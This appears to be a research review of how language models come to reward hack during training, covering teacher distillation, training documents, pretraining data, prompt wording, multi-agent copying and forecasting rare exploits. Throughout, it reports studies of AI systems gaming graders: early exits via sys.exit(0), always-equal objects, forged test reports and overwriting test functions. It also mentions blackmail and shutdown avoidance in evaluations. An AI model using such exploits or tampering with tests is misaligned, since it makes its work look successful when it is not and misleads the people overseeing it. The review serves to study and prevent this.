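### How a prior can carry an earlier flaw

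Flawed graders probably contributed at two points to the hacks in Countdown-Code's fine-tuning data, so the paper isn't clear evidence that reward hacking comes from the model's prior rather than from grader flaws.

The teacher, o4-mini, had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) imitates the company's production pipeline for models similar to o4-mini, and that pipeline includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code. If some of the graders in o4-mini's training accepted tampered tests, the model could have learned from them its habit of rewriting a test when stuck. The habit could also come from o4-mini's pretraining, and outsiders cannot tell which. A student model's prior may therefore result from a flawed grader in its teacher's training.

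Khalifa and colleagues then filtered the solutions with the same flawed test, following the common practice of keeping every solution that earned the reward. The filter removed about 400 of the 16,000 solutions. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, the filter discarded honest failures and kept successful hacks.

With a teacher this good, the hacks passed the filter but their share barely rose. On harder tasks, it could rise much more. If a teacher solves 20 percent of problems honestly, cheats on 5 percent and fails the other 75 percent, filtering out the failures raises the share of hacks from 5 percent to 20 percent.

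The same flaw therefore affected both the data the researchers selected and the rewards they gave the policy. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtering the data by checking answers against the original puzzle was enough to prevent hacking, even though the grader used in training could still be exploited. Such a filter needs a reliable way to recognize hacks, but it has to run only once, before training. In Countdown-Code the check is a line of arithmetic, though for ordinary software it may be as hard to build as a sound grader.

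A student model may also learn a teacher's bad habit from data with every visible hack removed. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained a student on the recorded actions of a teacher with a destructive habit. Even after a keyword filter and an auditor had checked the data, the student became more destructive when its instructions were ambiguous, but it mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. The clean version of Countdown-Code had no such effect, perhaps because its teacher, o4-mini, cheated so rarely that its honest solutions carried little trace of the habit.

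### Documents that describe hacking without showing it

Imitating a hack teaches a model what to write, but ordinary training text mostly contains less direct material, such as articles and papers that discuss how AI systems cheat. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions are enough to change behaviour. The work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and is presented as preliminary.

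Hu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents about an imaginary world, then continued training pretrained models on one set or the other. One set describes a Claude that tries to maximize its reward and always hacks when it can, and the other describes a Claude that follows the user's intent and never hacks. Neither set contains an example of a hack. Both mention reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come from what the documents claim and not from their topic.

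The main evaluation gave each model file-based tasks with an incentive to cut corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether each response met a description of hacking written for that task, such as exaggerating the phone's features. It also judged whether the tested model's private notes included reasoning about how to maximize reward. The table gives the percentage of responses for Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and for XL, the largest in a set of internal models.

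| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Descriptions alone therefore nearly doubled the rate of hacking in both models. In one of the other internal models, however, the documents about a hacking Claude produced no increase. The measure is also imprecise, because many people write flattering phone reviews without meaning to cheat, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless response could meet some of the criteria.

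A coding test more closely resembled the exploits in this field. The prompt showed the grading code, including a test function that the model could overwrite and comments pointing out this weakness. Before the test, Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker tried to overwrite the function in 0.09 percent of responses, compared with 0.02 percent for the model trained on neither set of documents and 0.01 percent for the model trained on documents claiming the opposite. Only the first model succeeded, in 0.03 percent of responses.

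These rates would hardly matter in a deployed product, but they could matter at the start of a training run. Qwen3-4B also started at 0.09 percent in *Steering RL Training*, and that was enough for hacking to take over. But making a rare exploit 4.5 times as common might not bring onset forward by much. It does so by about 15 steps under the simple growth law with s at 0.1, and it cuts the time to onset roughly in half under the version in which rare responses grow more slowly.

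### What later training removed

Most models go through further training before anyone uses them, so Hu and colleagues applied several versions of it to the Haiku models. Some versions used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and others used reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. All of them reduced test overwriting to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. The milder effects faded but did not always disappear. Hacking on the file-based tasks stayed slightly higher after every version, though some of these differences may be noise.

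Supervised fine-tuning removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning did. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning works on the model's own responses, so it has few chances to penalize a behaviour that the model rarely produces in harmless conversations.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a tendency hidden by later training could return. They took models that had been trained on the documents and then fine-tuned for helpfulness, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. They trained these models in a small reinforcement learning environment where the grader accepted both proper solutions and technically correct hacks. Hacking increased in every model, including those never trained on documents about a hacking Claude. The models trained on those documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

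So the documents clearly changed how the models reasoned before hacking. The experiment does not show that they made hacking more common by the end of training, and training with a grader that readily accepts hacks may lead almost any model to use them. A model that reasons about its reward might still be better at finding exploits that are harder to discover by chance, but this environment did not test that. Golechha and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they taught open models about exploits before reinforcement learning.

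Training on documents can also change a model's stated beliefs more reliably than its behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being well behaved. The model defended this belief under questioning and in debate, but the belief did not prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow from learning to hack.

### Changing the pretraining data itself

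The experiments so far start with a model that has finished pretraining. Even Hu and colleagues, whose documents resemble pretraining text, trained on a concentrated set of them at the end, when they have the most influence. Their results show that text can shift a prior, but not how much of an ordinary model's tendency to hack comes from the scattered mentions of cheating in trillions of tokens of web text. Answering that requires pretraining models from scratch on different data, which is expensive.

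In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data that mixed several sets of worked mathematics problems. Each set had a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one a model's solution resembled. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to school mathematics problems. The models quickly settled on the format of a single set and mostly stopped using the others.

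Models did not always settle on the format they used most at first. One model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 percent in that of TinyGSM, but it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the training problems. Small models usually settled on the format in which they were most accurate. When a grader accepts only correct solutions, a format's accuracy is comparable to an exploit's acceptance rate, so this result resembles Lyu and colleagues' finding that frequency alone is a poor predictor.

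Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining reversed the result. The new model's TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy fell. The extra data apparently affected which format took over, even though the model began with a similar mix of formats. If the same holds for exploits, sampling a model before reinforcement learning can miss part of what its pretraining contributed. However, the comparison involved two models, so the reversal might be due to chance. The formats are also legitimate ways to solve a problem, so the experiment bears on exploits only by analogy.

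In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to misbehaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion, varying only the text about AI. One version used ordinary web text. Another left out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. Two more added artificial stories, articles and papers, making up about 1 percent of the data, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

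Each model then answered two groups of questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in the first group but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
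|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining data clearly changed the answers, but random guessing would produce 50 percent, so the models trained on ordinary text and on stories of bad behaviour were not far from guessing. The benefit of the good examples is a stronger result than the harm done by the bad ones. That benefit persisted after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text.

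Choosing between two written options is very different from producing a working exploit unprompted. Tice and colleagues also did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their models could not learn from a flawed grader.

### Does the effect last through reinforcement learning?

OpenAI studied that question using the midtraining documents from the same study. It made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another on the same number about AI behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. None received safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

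The three versions still differed in the expected order on the two-option questions, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. Their average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent. These tests included coding problems that a program can pass only by cheating, because they demand an unachievable speed or an impossibly short solution, which makes them the closest that the work on AI discourse comes to measuring reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

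This is evidence against the idea that stories about bad AI are a major source of test tampering, at least for a model of this kind. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because the documents were mostly about deception, power and oversight, not about defeating a grader, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Public code may also affect the prior for test editing much more than science fiction does, and OpenAI did not vary the code.

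Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more lasting effect on a different kind of misbehaviour, the blackmail that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to in fictional tests. It concludes that because safety training had covered mainly conversations, models acting on their own fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AI behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

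In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas a flawed grader pushes against them. They say they do not expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that training on documents before fine-tuning can change which values a model learns from identical fine-tuning examples, but fine-tuning on good examples does not reward cheating either.

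The second premise is therefore well supported for the prior as a whole and for supervised fine-tuning in particular. For pretraining itself, the direct evidence covers only solution formats and answers to two-option questions. The missing experiment is to pretrain otherwise identical models with and without examples of test tampering, then train them all against the same flawed grader. Geodesic Research, the group behind the pretraining study by Tice and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that nobody had seriously tested how far a good starting point can protect a model during later reinforcement learning. It has begun such tests on large open models, but it changes midtraining and fine-tuning rather than pretraining, because existing models are more capable than any it could pretrain itself.

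## Knowing an exploit and being inclined to try it

Documents about cheating can teach a model how an exploit works, and they can also make it more likely to use one. A model that can explain why `sys.exit(0)` defeats a test suite may still never write that line when it answers a programming problem. Here, a model knows an exploit if it can describe it or carry it out on request. Its inclination is how often it uses an exploit it knows without being asked. Both terms describe the model's outputs, not its motives.

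A model's knowledge of an exploit has no effect on a training run if the model never uses it in rollouts. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured knowledge and hacking separately, by probing models for their understanding of the grader and counting their hacks. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters developed little understanding and hacked only 8 percent of the time. Hacking became visible only in models that also had a measurable understanding of the grader. Instruction tuning seemed to strengthen that understanding, while safety behaviour partly kept models from acting on it. Understanding the grader therefore seems necessary for hacking but not sufficient.

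### Planting knowledge of three exploits

The most useful experiment on this distinction comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where Golechha and colleagues set out to reproduce Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) with open models and open code. They say Anthropic found that models that learned to hack in its production environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The replication copied two ways of teaching a model about exploits before reinforcement learning: describing them in the system prompt and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents about them.

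Golechha and colleagues used four models: Olmo with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competitive programming problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 percent of them. The grader accepted the three exploits mentioned earlier: the early exit, the always-equal object and the forged test report.

To make the planted versions, the researchers generated about 70,000 articles, papers and blog posts describing these exploits and trained each model on them twice. They then briefly applied supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. Before any reinforcement learning, the planted models knew much more about the exploits than the original models but were barely more inclined to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the planted models mentioned the specific exploits 25 to 30 percent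 of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. On programming problems with no hint, the planted models used the exploits extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

Reinforcement learning then gave these results:

| Source of knowledge | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack, the 120B model less consistently |
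| Planted documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The last row exists because a configuration error left the exploit descriptions in the prompt of some planted runs. It is the most informative row for GPT-OSS. The planted GPT-OSS models faced the same grader with the same three flaws whether or not the prompt described the exploits, but they learned to hack only when it did. They already knew about the exploits from the documents, so the descriptions must have done more than inform them. Most likely, the descriptions made the exploits common enough in the rollouts for training to reinforce them.

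The system prompt in these runs described the exploits and explicitly asked the model not to use them. GPT-OSS hacked more with this prompt than with one that didn't mention the exploits. Prime Intellect's instruction to avoid metals had a similar effect when it brought the rewarded word "silver" forward.

For Olmo, the planted documents seem to have been enough to produce hacking, but only with changes to the training recipe. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the planted runs by sampling more rollouts per prompt than in the prompted runs and raising a limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to only about 1.2 percent, so a higher limit mainly helps rare behaviour. Comparing these runs with Olmo models trained with the same settings but without the documents or descriptions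 would show how much of the hacking the documents caused.

Another difference is that the planted Olmo models started from checkpoints with only pretraining and mid-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models started from OpenAI's finished releases. OpenAI's later training may have left GPT-OSS less inclined to use what it learned from the documents.

### Descriptions, prohibitions and approval

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) put hints in the prompt that revealed a loophole either directly or after one, two or three steps of reasoning. With the direct hint, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of reasoning slowed it down, but the reward eventually came close to the maximum in every version. Golechha and colleagues found that detailed English descriptions led the larger Olmo model to hack more consistently than subtle hints or ready-made code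 did. This suggests that a prompt does more than supply knowledge, since working code should otherwise have been at least as effective as English.

Forbidding hacking mostly delayed it. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six system prompts, some encouraging hacking and others forbidding it. The model learned to hack with all six, earliest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when the prompt forbade them.

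The growth law from the earlier discussion of takeover would predict this. A prohibition lowers the number of attempts at the start, but each violation still earns full reward. If a prohibition makes an exploit ten times rarer and the exploit's growth rate s is 0.1, the point at which half of all rollouts hack comes about 23 steps later. The delay could be longer for a very rare exploit, since the simple law underestimates how long such exploits take to spread. To prevent hacking altogether, a prohibition would have to make attempts so rare that the run never reinforces them enough for the exploit to spread.

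A prohibition has even less effect if it is added after the model has learned to hack. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) added a strongly worded prohibition partway through training. The hacking rate dropped but recovered shortly afterwards, and the model never mentioned the new instruction in the transcripts.

Documents can also change how inclined a model is to try exploits it already knows about. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the training prompt described the exploits to every model, but some models had first read roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. Those models learned to hack faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking within 10 to 15 steps. *Shallow Beliefs* attributes this to both the facts and the approval in the documents. Since every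 model had the exploits in its prompt, the approval probably accounts for much of the difference, although the documents may have explained the exploits better.

Models can also learn to hack from documents that don't approve of the exploits. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, four other open models did so after reading documents that called the exploits misaligned.

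### What changes when the prompt asks for hacks

EleutherAI separated knowing an exploit from being inclined to try it by comparing what models did with and without a request to hack. Its Qwen 3 models hardly learned to hack unless the prompt asked them to, whether they had a single attempt or several with feedback, and even when EleutherAI varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. In one run, EleutherAI's measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward.

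The Qwen models seldom tried an exploit unless asked to, even though every problem description contained a hint from which they could in principle work it out. The hints were disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, and the exploits ranged from inserting a particular string as a comment to changing the inputs from which the grader computed its expected answers. Ignorance therefore can't fully explain why the models seldom tried the exploits unasked.

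EleutherAI's fine-tuning results can be used to estimate roughly how inclined a model is to use the exploits it can find. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits when asked to. Without being asked, Qwen found less than 5 percent and GPT-OSS about 25 percent. Dividing the unasked rate by the asked rate gives less than 0.14 for Qwen and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS was therefore at least five times as inclined to use the new exploits, though the two models were about equally able to find them.

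The division is only approximate. A request can make a model search harder, so the asked rate measures more than stored knowledge. It is also only a lower bound on what the model could find with more effort. But the calculation fits another of EleutherAI's observations, that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was replacing part of the program with a mock version, an exploit that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found only after fine-tuning.

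Another Qwen 3 model, the Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training*, did learn to hack without being asked to. A single exploit worked on every problem in that environment, and the prompt named the function that the model needed to overwrite. EleutherAI's graders each accepted a different type of exploit, so a reward for one type helped with other problems only if the model generalized. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize a propensity to hack across coding problems, which Qwen3-4B did not need to do in the simpler environment.

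### Why GPT-OSS hacks in some studies and not in others

GPT-OSS readily used new exploits in EleutherAI's experiments, but neither version learned to hack from the documents that Golechha and colleagues planted. This is partly because EleutherAI's models had imitated actual exploits, whereas the models given planted documents had only read descriptions of them. Before much fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20B hacked at a rate of only about 0.03 percent, even on problems with hints, according to EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*.

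Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS has also learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without planted documents or descriptions of the exploits, and report that both models discovered their first hacks fairly easily. OpenAI's post-training therefore cannot have ruled out hacking in general, even though the same version of GPT-OSS had failed to learn from planted documents.

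The environments differed considerably. Yudelson and Ivanov used varied coding tasks with many possible exploits and arranged the tasks in a curriculum to encourage exploration. GPT-OSS learned to overwrite test files, to read the expected outputs and print them, and to replace the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success. Golechha and colleagues built their grader around three exploits. If a policy tries each of twelve exploits in 0.01 percent of rollouts, an environment that accepts all twelve rewards 0.12 percent of rollouts, while one that accepts only three rewards 0.03 percent. More kinds of exploit also give the model more chances to discover an easy one and generalize from it.

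How often a model can solve the problems honestly may also matter. Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems, especially in the more capable models. A model that is good at programming, such as GPT-OSS 120B, gets more reward from honest attempts, which reduces the advantage of an exploit.

The documents made GPT-OSS more responsive to descriptions of the exploits. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt described the exploits, the planted GPT-OSS models hacked more than the originals, while the planted Olmo models generally did not. This change had little chance to affect training when prompts didn't describe the exploits. Context also affected GPT-OSS 120B in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The model copied a teammate's early exit in about 1 percent of cases or fewer, but in 8 to 11 percent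 when the exit came from later code that hid it among normal lines and justified it in comments.

No study has varied these factors one at a time for GPT-OSS. The same models appear on both sides of the comparison, so the range of exploits and the wording of the prompts seem more likely explanations than a fixed readiness or reluctance to hack. The planted models also had an extra round of instruction tuning, which might have reduced their tendency to hack.

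### The environment acts twice

These results mean that a model has no single propensity for an exploit. It has one for each prompt, or an average over a set of prompts. The exposure formula can show this explicitly:

exposure = N × P(attempt | policy, prompt) × acceptance rate

The environment supplies both the acceptance rate and the prompt, so it affects hacking through what the grader rewards and what the prompt suggests. The prompt includes everything the model reads before it answers, such as file names, visible tests, code comments and error messages.

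Suppose that naming a test function raises the rate at which a model overwrites it from 1 in 100,000 rollouts to 1 in 1,000. If the rate stayed at its starting value, the expected number of attempts in a run of 76,800 rollouts would rise from about 0.8 to 77. Only the run that names the function is almost certain to discover the exploit. Both runs use the same model and the same flawed grader, so inspecting the grading code would not reveal the difference.

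Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on how often a model hacks. *Steering RL Training* tested a version of its prompt explaining that `run_tests()` uses assertions and raises an error if a test fails. After training, the model hacked in about 21 percent of responses, compared with 79 percent under the original wording, possibly because the original named the function without saying what it did, which made it more natural for the model to write a harmless-looking version. However, the researchers ran this variation only once, and their results varied considerably between runs.

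Hacking learned under one prompt may also disappear under another. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models on their number puzzles, adding a passage to the prompt that explained how to override the test. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100 percent of the time during training but almost stopped when the researchers removed the passage, so an evaluation without it would have missed nearly all of the hacking. In *Steering RL Training*, changing the prompt back reduced hacking less reliably. Some models then hacked little, while others retained the behaviour almost completely.

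The model's earlier training is just as important even though the prompt influences its behavior. The sentence "do not use these exploits" changes a policy's responses only because of what the model learned about instructions, and the same hint led to very different hacking rates in Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. To predict which exploits a run will find, engineers need to sample the starting policy on the actual training prompts. Asking the model what it knows about reward hacking, or measuring its hacking rate on different problems, is a poor substitute.

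### One accepted cheat

A teammate's work can also be part of the prompt. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of a language model with tools for editing and testing code. Every problem included a test with a wrong expected value, so any correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or treat their inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

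Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated when this record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. The model's parameters never changed, so the record alone accounts for the increase.

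An accepted cheat gives an agent both a method and apparent permission, and Vaid tested the two separately. To test the method alone, he showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, which raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. To test permission alone, he told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this. Permission seems to have had the larger effect, although the two comparisons come from different experiments.

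Other results suggest that permission matters. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But most agents still copied the cheat, so the method must matter too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. In the first experiment, attributing the working cheat to an accepted teammate made no difference, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

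*Steering RL Training* objects that, in experiments with wrong tests, a model may be unsure whether to follow the instructions or the tests. Vaid's explicit rules reduce this ambiguity but may not remove it. When the record included a note acknowledging that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna. Without the note, some agents may have treated the wrong value as part of the task.

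The cheating rate depended as much on the model as on the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid argues that a lack of ability is therefore an unlikely explanation and suggests that differences in alignment training may be partly responsible.

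The effect also depended on what stayed in the context. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid's agents did not learn from rewards, so the experiments measure the agents' propensity to exploit, not how reinforcement learning would change it. If developers used such records as prompts in a training run, one accepted exploit could make every later rollout that included it more likely to try an exploit, before any update changed the model. Vaid says it is still an open question whether accepted cheats have lasting effects when they enter a shared memory or a training set.

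## Whether first exploits are accidents or found by reasoning

A policy can find its first rewarded exploit in two ways. An ordinary attempt at the task may happen to pass a flawed check, or the policy may examine the grader and design a response to satisfy it. People often describe reward hacking as a model stumbling on a loophole, which fits the boat in CoastRunners, since it steered erratically until it hit the lagoon. The description fits language models less well, because they can read the prompt, list the files in their workspace and work out how the grader works.

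A policy can find an exploit by accident or by reasoning without remembering it from earlier training. An accident depends on the policy's ordinary habits, such as which helper functions it writes alongside its solution. Reasoned discovery depends on general skill at reading code, and could produce an exploit that appears nowhere in the training data. The second premise, that the prior largely sets what the policy samples, may hold in both cases, but the prior supplies habits in the first and skill in the second.

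### Early exploits that look accidental

The most direct evidence for accidents comes from EleutherAI's second study of reward hacking (2026), an attempt to forecast exploits while they were still too rare to observe. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, saved copies of the model during training, and sampled each copy on coding problems built around ten other types of exploit. It then searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

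| Checkpoint | Share of all responses that exploited the grader | Exploits searched | Exploits with none of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

Early in training, most exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned exploiting anything. Even at checkpoint 44, the first word about exploiting typically appeared 41 percent of the way through the reasoning, so many of the later exploits also began as ordinary attempts. If the exploits whose reasoning was searched for such words are representative, exploits without them became about four times as common between checkpoints 15 and 44, and exploits with them became more than thirty times as common.

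These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The first represents only three exploits out of four. A keyword search also misses reasoning in which the model plans an exploit in neutral language, for example by noting that the grader accepts a certain error code and deciding to return it. And, as in EleutherAI's first study, every prompt contained a hint about how to exploit the grader. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits, one of which uses a comment containing a string that makes the grader skip its tests. A model could copy that string from the prompt without any plan, but it would almost never write it by chance, so "accidental" here means an unplanned use of information from the prompt.

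Complicated exploits appeared later. For four of the ten types, EleutherAI saw no successes before checkpoint 25. One of the four requires the program to look outside its own function and read the expected answer from the grader's variables, which an honest attempt is very unlikely to do.

EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it allowed more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve and avoided persistent software problems with GPT-OSS. The study therefore shows how new types of exploit emerge in a model learning to imitate other types, but not which of the new ones a reward would have strengthened.

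### Why the forecast missed the accidents

To measure an exploit with a probability of one in a billion by ordinary sampling, a developer would need billions of responses. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws from a second distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the difference. Let y be the opening words of a response's reasoning, p(y) the probability that the tested model writes them, and q(y) the probability that a second model does. Then

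P(exploit) = average of E · p(y)/q(y), over openings y drawn from q

where E is 1 if the tested model, continuing from y, produces a working exploit and 0 otherwise. An opening that the tested model would hardly ever write gets a tiny weight.

The second model was a copy of GPT-OSS that EleutherAI had fine-tuned to output exploits with no reasoning. When it reasoned before answering, it still produced exploits in about 34 percent of cases. Its reasoning usually showed that it intended to, so it was a good source of deliberate openings but not of innocent ones.

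The formula is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every possible opening, but a finite sample can miss the openings that lead to most exploits. Suppose the tested model begins by talking about an exploit once in 100 million responses, and half of those responses succeed. The rest of the time it begins normally, and 3 in 10,000 of those responses exploit the grader by accident. The true rate is about 3 in 10,000, but a sample containing only openings that talk about an exploit gives an estimate of 5 in a billion.

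EleutherAI's actual figures were similar. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate of 2.9 in 10,000. The estimate came close to the measured rate only once exploits were common, and then it overshot, at one point giving an impossible probability of 1.4. For the four complicated types, the estimate was already close at checkpoint 25, at 0.081 percent against a measured 0.099 percent. We would expect this if the model found those exploits mainly by deliberate reasoning, but the estimates were noisy and were five times too low at a later checkpoint.

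The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size because it correctly separated exploit types that later became common from those that did not. However, the test was easy, since it mainly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on unrelated data.

### Which route a reward strengthens

GRPO reinforces every token of a rewarded rollout, including the reasoning. But ordinary reasoning also precedes most of the failures, so an occasional lucky pass reinforces it little overall. For example, suppose 10 percent of rollouts earn a reward. Ordinary reasoning leads to a reward at roughly that rate, so its average advantage is close to zero under the formula from the experiments on judges. If reasoning about the grader leads to a reward half the time, its average advantage is about 1.3.

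Deliberate reasoning can produce exploits far more often than ordinary reasoning. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, giving the tested model the first 100 words of the second model's reasoning raised its exploit rate from about 0.03 to 18.6 percent. Most of the early rewards may therefore come from accidents, while selection favours the rarer rollouts in which the model reasons about the grader, if there are any.

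Reinforcement can also strengthen a piece of output without any reasoning about why it works. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the policy could not infer the rewarded word from the prompt, yet words such as "Midnight" still came to dominate its output, so an exploit that simple can be found by accident.

### Learning to predict the grader

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026) tracked how a policy's understanding of its grader developed during reinforcement learning. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. Code could pass the grader without solving the problem by exiting early, using an object that always compares as equal, or adding a file that changes how the testing software behaves. The prompts contained only the problem, with no mention of the tests or their flaws.

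At intervals, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and why the grader would accept a wrong solution. Two other language models scored the answers. The policy's scores passed a set threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Hacking did not reach a sustained 25 percent of rollouts until about step 164.

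So the policy could explain exploits well before it used them often, but not before it first used them. In an example from step 40, the policy already returns an object that always compares as equal and explains that this ensures equality with the target. By step 140, it writes in its reasoning that the same trick doesn't solve the problem, but submits it because the tests will accept it. The policy also became less likely to describe a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions, doing so 82 percent of the time at step 40 and 14 percent at step 200.

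The hack at step 40 doesn't fit neatly as either an accident or a product of reasoning. The policy was aiming at the comparison that decides the reward, so the hack wasn't an accident, but the policy's reasoning didn't distinguish passing that comparison from solving the problem. Reinforcement learning then made the hack more common, and an accurate account of why it worked came later.

The scores also helped predict hacking. Among checkpoints where the policy hacked in fewer than 5 percent of rollouts, those with low scores had a hacking rate of 5 percent twenty steps later, compared with 37 percent for those with high scores. Removing the internal activity associated with all three abilities lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy when no grader was involved, which is some evidence of a causal link. But the removal also turned some partly correct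 solutions into failures, so its effect was not limited to hacking.

Another result is relevant to EleutherAI's keyword search. Direct questions showed that the policy understood exploits, but about a third of that understanding was missing from its written reasoning. A policy may answer a question about the grader without having used that knowledge in its solution, but the gap is large enough that the absence of an exploit from the written reasoning is weak evidence that the policy found it by accident.

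### Rewriting the tests, badly and then well

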